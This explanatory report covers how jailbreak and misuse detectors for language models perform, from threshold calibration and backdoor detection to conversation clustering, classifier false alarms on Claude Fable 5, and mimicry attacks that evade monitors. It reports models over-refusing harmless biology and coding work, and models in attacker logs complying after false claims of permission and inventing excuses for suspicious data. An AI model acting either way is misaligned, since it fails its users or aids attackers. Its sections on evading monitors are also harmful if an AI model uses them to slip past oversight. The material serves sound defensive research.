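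AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to protection. Suppose every prompt in an attack family scores higher than 920 of 1,000 harmless prompts and lower than the other 80. The AUROC is high, at 0.92, but an operator who allows 5% false positives has to set the threshold above 950 of the harmless prompts, so the detector misses the whole family.

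The operator also needs data to choose the threshold, which is set so that 95% of a sample of harmless prompts score below it. Tehabsim and colleagues first used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Sampling error with 200 prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not 27%. The real prompts scored higher than the curated ones. On a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly flagged more than the intended 5% of harmless prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

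A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. With the Dolly threshold on Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the families, but flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. After recalibration on real prompts, it caught 57.0% of attacks and flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts.

That average hides large gaps. One family of attacks adds strings of odd text to a request. On Llama-3, MTK ranked this family with an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of it after recalibration, almost exactly as in the invented example. On Llama-2, detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator could close that gap by accepting about two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts, but would need examples of the attack to know the gap existed.

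Adding the odd text made MTK miss requests it would otherwise have caught. On Llama-3, MTK caught 96.9% of 850 different harmful requests without the text and 0.7% with it. The far simpler perplexity baseline caught every prompt in the original odd-text family on three of the four models, even when limited to 1% false positives. But it averaged only 9% to 17% across all twelve families, because most of them use fluent language.

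At the 1% budget, the best internal detector was the probe on Llama-3, which caught an average of 41.6% of attacks. On the other models, the probe caught between 19% and 36%. Like the network detectors in DARPA's evaluations, a detector could do respectably overall and still miss some kinds of attack almost completely.

### Repairing one gap and opening others

An operator who learns of a gap can add examples of the attack. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts similar to the odd-text family but not in the test, then reset the threshold to allow 5% false positives. The table shows the percentage of attacks that MTK caught before and after the change.

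| Model | Odd-text family, before | Odd-text family, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

The change closed the gap completely on Llama-3 and Vicuna but somewhat reduced detection of the other families. On Mistral, it reduced detection of every family, including the one the new examples were meant to catch. As a control, the researchers swapped in ordinary harmful prompts. This changed very little on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the look-alikes caused the effect there. On Llama-2, the ordinary prompts reduced detection of the other families as much as the look-alikes did.

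One likely reason for the trade-off is the fixed budget for false alarms. If new reference prompts raise the scores of some harmless prompts, the threshold has to rise for every kind of attack. Peng and colleagues found large benefits from retraining a classifier on imitations of a new attack, but they tested it only on the same strategies and altered versions of them, so their experiment couldn't reveal a loss on unrelated attacks. Developers who retrain a detector after each discovery should check it against the old attacks as well as the new one.

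Detection also depends heavily on chance. When the researchers redrew MTK's reference prompts at random and kept everything else the same, detection of the odd-text family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, so a developer who tested only one draw could have reported either figure.

These results may make current systems look worse than they are. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the probe was trained on 1,600 prompts, far fewer than a large developer could generate. All five detectors also examined only the prompt. A missed jailbreak does not always lead to harm. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 contained harmful content that somebody could act on.

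In another respect, the results overstate how well the detectors work, because the attacks were public and nobody adapted them to the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues also caution that their margins of error don't cover strategies outside the twelve families.

### An anomaly detector with no attack data

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector, LCF, that learns from about 200 harmless examples and no attacks. It is therefore an anomaly detector in the same sense as the early monitors of computer users.

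A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which modifies the activations it receives from the one below. LCF takes the activations h at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes how much they change from each layer to the next:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.

This gives a list of several thousand numbers for each layer. From the harmless examples, LCF has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the list. The layer's score is

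sₗ = √(Σ ((δ − μ)/σ)²),

where the sum runs over the list. Suppose the list has only two numbers. The first is 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second is 0.5, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The second number moved less, but it contributes far more because it hardly varies in normal use. Min and colleagues found that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in such quiet dimensions.

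LCF then converts each layer's score into a number of standard deviations from its average, which gives a list z, and combines the layers:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)).

Here z̄ is the average list for harmless examples, and P is the inverse of a matrix that records how the layers' scores vary together. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both scores are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, D is about 8.9, because harmless prompts almost never produce that combination.

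LCF scores each of the 200 harmless examples against the other 199, then sets the threshold at the value of D that 90% of them stay below. All this adds less than 0.1% to the model's running time.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on three kinds of jailbreak and, as a control, on harmful requests in plain words. The table shows the percentage of each that LCF flagged.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Well-known role-play template | Strings of gibberish | Softer role-play | Plain harmful requests |
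|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 92.0% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 100% | 84.5% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 92.0% |

This is impressive for a detector that has never seen an attack, and it is evidence that an anomaly detector can catch unlisted jailbreaks. But on every model, LCF missed its target of 10% false positives, and it raised the most false alarms on the model where it detected attacks best.

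The last column is more worrying. On Llama-3, LCF flagged 27% of plain harmful requests and 13% of harmless prompts, so a harmful request was only about twice as likely to raise an alarm. LCF mostly detects unusual prompts, and a plainly worded harmful request isn't unusual. The model will usually refuse such a request itself, but a jailbreak that reads like ordinary prose might get past both the model and LCF.

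The activations contained information about harm. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, separated the plain harmful requests from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models. This result doesn't show that it would catch a new attack, because its training and test examples came from the same collections. The same caution applies to the detector in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), which was trained on labelled jailbreaks.

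LCF did better on prompt injections. On all four models, it caught every ordinary-language instruction that the researchers had planted in emails and programming questions, with a false positive rate of 13% to 19%. It also caught all the malicious code planted in emails, where code is out of place. When the malicious code was planted in programming questions, LCF caught all of it on the largest model but only 43% on Llama-3. Each setting needed its own harmless examples, because a threshold set using general instructions didn't work for email or code.

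The main experiment concerned backdoors, behaviours that someone has secretly trained into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. A defender who downloads such a model cannot list the triggers. On two of the four models, fewer than 1% of triggered prompts got past LCF on average. On each of the other two, one backdoor out of 14 got past it about 77% of the time. Min and colleagues left these two backdoors out of their main averages because the models behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts. Including them brings the averages for those two models to 9.4% and 6.8%.

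### Looking for patterns across a whole service

All of these detectors examine one prompt at a time, so they can't detect misuse that only shows up across many prompts. If 300 accounts each ask for search keywords about the same obscure product, the pattern is unusual even though each request is ordinary.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, a system that Anthropic built to find such groups. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Another model writes a title and description for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy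 that a person can browse.

Clio can find misuse that nobody described in advance. A person still has to recognise the misuse in a cluster, but that is much easier than imagining it beforehand. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search keywords on a single topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster came from accounts that used an identical, elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Some of these campaigns used formats that would have evaded a simple search for matching text.

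Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, because it knew its red team could not have anticipated every risk.

Clustering can also reveal what a harm classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. The method treats the language model's ratings as correct, so it can't find mistakes that both systems share.

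In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But Clio is poor at finding rare misuse. If a service has 100 million conversations and analysts take a random sample of a million, a campaign of 500 conversations will contribute about five, probably too few to form a recognisable cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

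Privacy protections can make small campaigns even harder to see. For general research, Clio discards small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. For safety work, Anthropic switches this protection off and lets a small number of authorised staff trace clusters to accounts. Looking for unknown misuse therefore requires more intrusion into users' conversations than research on ordinary use.

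Anthropic has since published regular reports on misuse, including three in 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, from fake dating apps to surveillance of dissidents. These cases show that investigation after release finds serious misuse, but they do not test clustering. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources.

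### How new real attacks are

The value of catching new attacks depends partly on how often criminals need them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyzes prompt logs that attackers left on computers running AI coding tools. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied.

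In one log, a man asked a model to help him send bulk email, saying he wanted to advertise to former users of his website. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When he claimed that the addresses came from his old site, the model accepted this and invented an explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies. Another attacker got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to resist as his intentions became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

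Some models did resist attackers. One would not test a company's systems without written proof of authorisation. In another case, a model repeatedly refused an attacker, who then switched to one without safeguards and got what he wanted. A monitor on the service he tried first could have worked perfectly without preventing that attack.

A detector of unusual prompts would have helped little in most of these conversations, because the requests were familiar and the models could not check the claims. Better access control might have prevented more harm than better detection of new jailbreaks.

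The logs come from people who failed to clean up after themselves, so they probably over-represent careless attackers. They also mostly concern cybercrime, where the dual-use problem is worst. Attackers have no reason to invent new techniques while a simple lie works, but stronger safeguards would make novelty more valuable. Claiming to have permission doesn't get an attacker past the classifiers that guard weapons information, so new techniques may be the only way through.

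Attackers who do need novel attacks can now produce them quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until it went undetected. This is a problem for detectors that match known signatures, but less of one for a monitor on the model rebuilding the malware, because the model's task stays the same each time.

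Attackers' uses of a model also seem less varied than the ways they ask for its help. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of AI-enabled cyberattacks onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. This supports the view that developers can list most harms even when they can't list the jailbreaks.

From December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, the models with its strongest cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred attackers or stopped them early. But Fable was publicly available for only about two months of that period, and the finding excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

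### What harm classifiers can catch

Harm classifiers can catch new disguises for a harm they have learned to recognise, but their success rate varies widely. The small probe in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiment caught between 19% and 42% of attacks at a 1% budget, whereas Anthropic's best probe and its earlier classifiers both caught more than 95% of attacks new to them.

Several differences could explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject, while the small probe had to recognise every kind of harm. The classifiers were also trained on much more data, including many known jailbreaks, and they examine the answer as well as the prompt. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so a developer with a small classifier that reads only prompts cannot assume it will match Anthropic's results.

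Even with high averages, a classifier may miss almost every attack in one family. To look for such a family, a developer can leave each known family out of the training data in turn and measure how much of it the classifier catches at the threshold used in deployment. This test covers only disguises, so a harm missing from the developer's list or a false claim of permission needs a different remedy.

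### What anomaly detectors can catch

Anomaly detectors can catch unlisted attacks that look strange, and LCF is good evidence that these include several common kinds of jailbreak. They are much less reliable against harmful requests written in ordinary language. Their false-positive rates are also far too high for blocking prompts on a general chatbot, where even a 1% rate would interrupt many innocent people.

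An anomaly detector could select which prompts a more careful classifier examines. LCF flagged between 13% and 22% of harmless prompts, so it would send that classifier roughly two to four times as much traffic as the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe did. The extra computation might be acceptable, but a bigger problem is that the second classifier would never check an ordinary-looking attack that LCF had missed. Running the two side by side, with an alarm from either one leading to a closer look, would be safer.

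Anomaly detection suits not only assistants with a narrow job but also analysis of a whole service, where one analyst can review a cluster of thousands of conversations at once. The analyst can dismiss a harmless cluster without interrupting any users.

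## What false alarms cost

As attacks become rarer, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. In 2000, Axelsson calculated how low the false-positive rate has to be before an operator can trust an alarm. He was writing about computer networks, but the same arithmetic applies to prompts.

### Rare attacks and unreliable alarms

Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test is positive for 99 of the 100 who are ill and for 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

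For a detector, Bayes' theorem gives the precision, or the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm).

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. True alarms then make up a share bd of all items, and false alarms a share (1 − b)f. The formula then becomes

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Axelsson applied this to an imaginary office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so b is 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. If a detector catches every intrusion and flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, its precision is 0.00002/(0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), or just over 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision drops to 58%.

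When attacks are this rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so there are about bd/f true alarms for every false one. Improving d from 0.7 to 1, its maximum, multiplies that ratio by only 1.4. Reducing f from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 100. With f at 1 in 1,000, even a detector that never missed an intrusion would have a precision of about 2%.

Axelsson then compared published detectors with his requirement of a 70% detection rate at 1 false alarm per 100,000 events. Where a study gave a range of results, he used the most favorable. Two anomaly detectors from a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best detector in DARPA's 1998 evaluation came close to the requirement, as did two of the methods that Warrender and colleagues had tried on system calls. Several others raised between ten and 1,000 times too many false alarms, so between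 one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would have been real.

He doubted that the better results would hold up elsewhere. DARPA's organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing, but he suspected that they had not changed the harmless traffic. If so, the test would not have revealed the false alarms that a detector with too narrow a definition of normal activity would raise on new traffic.

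### The same calculation for a chat service

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial in which Anthropic's system flagged that share of all traffic. Each day, the monitor would raise 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

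The 100 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Harmful exchanges a day | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |

Every row assumes the same detector. With 100 harmful exchanges a day, the operator would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.0009% for half the alarms to be real.

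### Who pays

A precision of 1.8% may still be acceptable, depending on what each alarm sets off.

If analysts spend ten minutes on each alarm, 5,090 alarms a day take about 850 hours, which is more than 100 full-time jobs. The developer pays the analysts' wages, and innocent users lose privacy because strangers read their conversations.

An alarm that only sends the exchange to a second classifier, as in Anthropic's two-stage design, uses little extra computation. If the second classifier clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones, 81 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, a precision of 62%. However, the system now misses 19 harmful exchanges instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, though a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose might easily confuse both.

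If a false alarm sends a request to a weaker model, the user may get a worse answer. A student with a homework question may never notice the difference, but someone who chose the stronger model for a hard problem loses the benefit they chose it for. An outright refusal is worse, particularly for automated work, where one unexpected error can stop a long job.

In the first row of the table, there are about 56 false alarms for every true one. Blocking on every alarm is therefore worthwhile if stopping one harmful answer matters more than inconveniencing about 56 innocent people. It obviously does if the answer explains how to make a nerve agent, but probably doesn't if the answer is a spam email. Blocking the nerve agent instructions protects the whole public, most of whom are not the users who lose their answers to false alarms.

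An operator can also wait before acting on an alarm. Acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing a series of decisions under uncertainty. Because that policy is hard to put into practice, the study also tests a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, the simpler version did better than several policies in common use, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a set number of alarms.

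Strike rules, which act only after several alarms, filter out a chat service's random false alarms but concentrate the systematic ones on a few people. A user with 200 exchanges a month and a false-positive rate of 0.05% can expect 0.1 false alarms a month. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three or more in a month would be about 1 in 6,500, so three strikes would suggest misuse. But a virologist's false alarms are not independent, because the virologist's daily work keeps causing them. Waiting of any kind is also a poor policy where a single answer could do great harm.

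### When people stop responding

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was optimistic. No one had run experiments on intrusion detection staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false, and would treat every alarm with extreme scepticism. He also cited advice from 1948 that anyone breaking into a guarded building should do it during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

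This is now known as alarm fatigue, and security writers often illustrate it with the retailer Target, from which criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers in late 2013. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that Target's malware detector had raised alarms in time, and that monitoring staff in Bangalore had passed them to the security team in Minneapolis, which didn't act. Target replied that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. The case shows that a correct alarm doesn't help if nobody acts on it. It is harder to say whether earlier false alarms caused the mistake, because the public accounts don't establish how many the team had been getting from that detector.

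Even if analysts never tire, their time is limited. Suppose the chat service's analysts can review 1,000 alarms a day. If they pick at random from the 5,090 alarms, they will find about 18 of the 90 real ones. Now suppose a higher threshold catches only 60% of harmful exchanges but flags 0.005% of harmless ones. The analysts can then review all 560 alarms and will find 60 real ones, more than three times as many, even though the monitor detects fewer. Reviewing the highest-scoring exchanges first has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

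A second classifier doesn't get tired, so automated checks avoid this problem, but checks that rely on the user may not. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent and asks the user whether to continue, a user who has seen 20 needless pauses may well approve the next request without reading it.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer choosing to raise many false alarms. When it came out in June 2026, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". It used the drug captopril to show why harmful and legitimate biology queries are hard to separate. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop this treatment for high blood pressure.

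In cybersecurity, the margin also included harmless work. Anthropic lists debugging, log analysis and security training as benign uses, so blocking them counts as a false positive. A second category, "low-risk dual use", includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but deliberately blocked a large fraction of them.

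People who worked in the affected fields complained at once. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, a security research group, said Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Silicon Canals reports that journalists who asked "What are mitochondria" got their answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier fired in new coding sessions where the only input was "Hello".

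Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and stored memory, which may explain the last complaint. Someone who models diseases for a living may trigger them before asking anything.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the wide margin in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards, so users would have got the weaker model all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good argument for most users, who gained a better model and rarely triggered a classifier. It is much weaker for a biologist who still mostly got Opus 4.8 after the launch.

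### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Mowshowitz's 5% comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai, a security executive quoted by SecurityWeek, mistook this trigger rate for a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and said that his own tests had found a far higher rate.

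Anthropic's figure includes correct alarms, and it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If a session has 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of an alarm, a 5% rate per session corresponds to about 0.26% per exchange. The figure is also an average over all users, so it would be the same if 5% of them saw an alarm in every session and the rest never saw one.

Independent tests show that the burden of false alarms was uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the results of several organisations that tried to evaluate Fable 5 in June. An unsigned study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested the model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) used medical benchmarks, including RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases.

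| Test | Share refused or sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten general tests) | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | about 35% |
| 120 exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| RareBench | 99.4% |

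These rates depend on which questions the testers chose, so they don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. The 36%, for example, would have been lower with more philosophy questions and higher with more biology questions. The breakdown by subject is more useful. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology, the riskiest subject tested. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 in computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions themselves were not the problem. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between biology and virology could be chance, but there is no sign that the classifier distinguished schoolwork from dangerous research.

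The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Handing over the flagged questions therefore prevented most of the loss, though harder work may suffer more. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards passed to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, since the flagged ones were mostly scientific.

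For many business customers, a false alarm meant a refusal instead of an answer from another model. The biomedical study recorded 1,945 refusals and no answers from another model, which it presents as contradicting Anthropic's announcement. The difference seems to come from a setting. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but developers who connect their software directly to the model have to turn switching on, and until they do, a flagged request fails. In 39 of 305 refusals on one of the medical tests, the model had already produced substantial clinical reasoning before it was blocked.

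### A new classifier for routine coding

Before Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' bypass. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them very strong.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the increase. It still considered the bypass minor. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

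If Anthropic is right about this, the new classifier prevented very little harm while subjecting programmers to false alarms. It may still have been worthwhile, since those programmers had no access to Fable 5 at all during the suspension. But the government had intervened within days of a missed attack, while thousands of false alarms had led only to complaints. That difference gives a developer a strong incentive to set its thresholds too low.

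### What fell by 85%

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The August announcement reports an 85% fall in all biology-related switches to a weaker model, in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, instead gives 85% as the fall in alarms on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

An 85% drop in all alarms differs from an 85% drop in false alarms. Suppose the old classifier raised 1,000 alarms, 100 on dual-use research it was meant to catch and 900 on elementary questions. If all alarms fell by 85%, 150 would remain. Assuming these included the 100 intended ones, false alarms would have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If only the false alarms fell by 85%, 135 of them would remain, and the total would have fallen by 76.5%.

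The improvement is large on either reading, but neither gives the rate of false alarms that users now face. If the launch classifier blocked nearly every question in elementary biology, as the small exam test suggests, an 85% reduction would still leave roughly one in seven blocked. Anthropic also has not published how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses. The false-alarm figure means little without that number, because switching the classifier off would also eliminate its false alarms.

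In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity and, elsewhere on the same page, about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the fall came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 allows users to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often blocked. The classifier may also have become more accurate, but we can't tell from the 60% figure whether or how much that contributed.

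The false-positive rate depends on what a developer counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines false positives as blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under this definition, blocking a professional who tests clients' systems for weaknesses with their permission counts as a success, even though the professional is doing nothing wrong. The rate would be higher if it counted every block on a harmless user.

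### The position under Fable 5.2

The current model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it keeps strong safeguards in both fields, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. A laboratory that uses this route does the paperwork once instead of dealing with blocked requests every day. Small teams and independent researchers may find the paperwork harder.

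The classifiers still apply to everyone else. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns of frequent switching even for routine cybersecurity tasks, and advises against using Fable for professional biology or drug development. A flagged conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the alarm again because the original request is still in the conversation.

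According to the same page, Anthropic charges for a request even if a classifier for biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model blocks it before any answer appears. Anthropic explains that charging for these blocks disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Blocks in other categories are free if they come before the answer starts. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had written.

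Charging for blocked requests is a sensible way to make repeated attacks more expensive. But when the classifier mistakenly blocks a biologist's harmless request, the biologist pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

### Refusals that come from retraining

Testing before release doesn't interrupt users, but the fixes that follow can. When a red team finds a jailbreak, the developer may train the model to refuse similar requests, and the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

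*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, showed that adding a few hundred safety examples to a model's training made it substantially safer, but adding too many made it refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Paul Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to test for such mistakes, using questions like how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright.

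Developers have improved since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, while still responding safely to single harmful requests. But results vary widely by subject. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Two systems can therefore refuse dangerous material at similar rates while one refuses almost six times as much harmless material. The test doesn't show whether training or a separate classifier caused the refusals, so it can't be used to determine which method produces more false alarms.

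False-alarm statistics can easily miss over-refusal. Sonnet 5 raised no false alarms on the sequences it agreed to judge, but its false-alarm rate is 37.6% if refusals count as alarms.

A refusal by the model is in some ways less disruptive for the user than a block by a classifier. The refusal can include an explanation, a question about the purpose of the request, or help with the harmless part, while a block usually comes with a standard notice. But false alarms from a classifier are easier for a developer to manage, because the developer can count the alarms, move the threshold and route flagged requests elsewhere. A refusal learned in training looks like any other answer and has no threshold to adjust, so reducing unnecessary refusals generally requires training the model again and repeating the safety tests.

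## How far attackers can evade a monitor

A detection rate measures how well a monitor caught the attacks in one test. Attackers who know about the monitor can change their attacks, so the rate may not hold for later attacks. Security researchers have studied such adaptive attackers since at least the 1990s, first on computer networks.

### When the monitor and its target disagree

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines detectors that read copies of the packets (small units of data) crossing a network. The detector has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, and operating systems differ in how they handle odd packets. If the detector accepts a packet that the computer discards, an attacker can insert distracting material that only the detector reads. If the detector discards a packet that the computer accepts, part of the attack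 arrives unexamined. Making the detector stricter reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular detection products and found that all of them could be evaded. Some of the faults were so basic that Ptacek and Newsham doubted whether anyone had tested the products in depth. Others had no obvious fix, because the detector lacked information about the receiving computer.

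A separate classifier has a similar weakness if it interprets a prompt differently from the language model it guards. Probes and output classifiers partly avoid this, because a probe reads the model's activations and an output classifier examines the model's answer.

Ptacek and Newsham also warned that an attacker could exploit a detector's automatic responses by forging an attack that seemed to come from an important server, which the detector would then cut off. Similarly, someone might plant text on a web page to make a classifier block any assistant that reads it. Chat services do have an advantage when a monitor crashes, because they can withhold answers until it is working again, whereas traffic continues unchecked when a passive network detector crashes.

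### Attacks that look normal

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, a descendant of Forrest and colleagues' system-call monitor. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack is possible exactly when

A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one sequence belongs to both sets. Because pH judged calls in short windows, Wagner and Soto could describe both sets precisely and search for an overlap by computer in less than a second.

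The search found no way to hide the original attack, because three of its calls would always have produced a mismatch with pH's record of normal activity. The researchers therefore replaced that attack, which opened an interactive session on the machine, with one that only added an administrator's account to the password file. The program then found a sequence of more than 130 calls that pH would accept, only eight of which carried out the attack. This took a few hours once the software was written.

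Wagner and Soto's experiment covered one attack on one program, and they never ran the disguised version against a live machine. It showed that mimicry was possible, but not how often real attackers would manage it. A defender can run the same search before deploying a detector, and Wagner and Soto recommended that anyone proposing a new design analyse how attackers might evade it.

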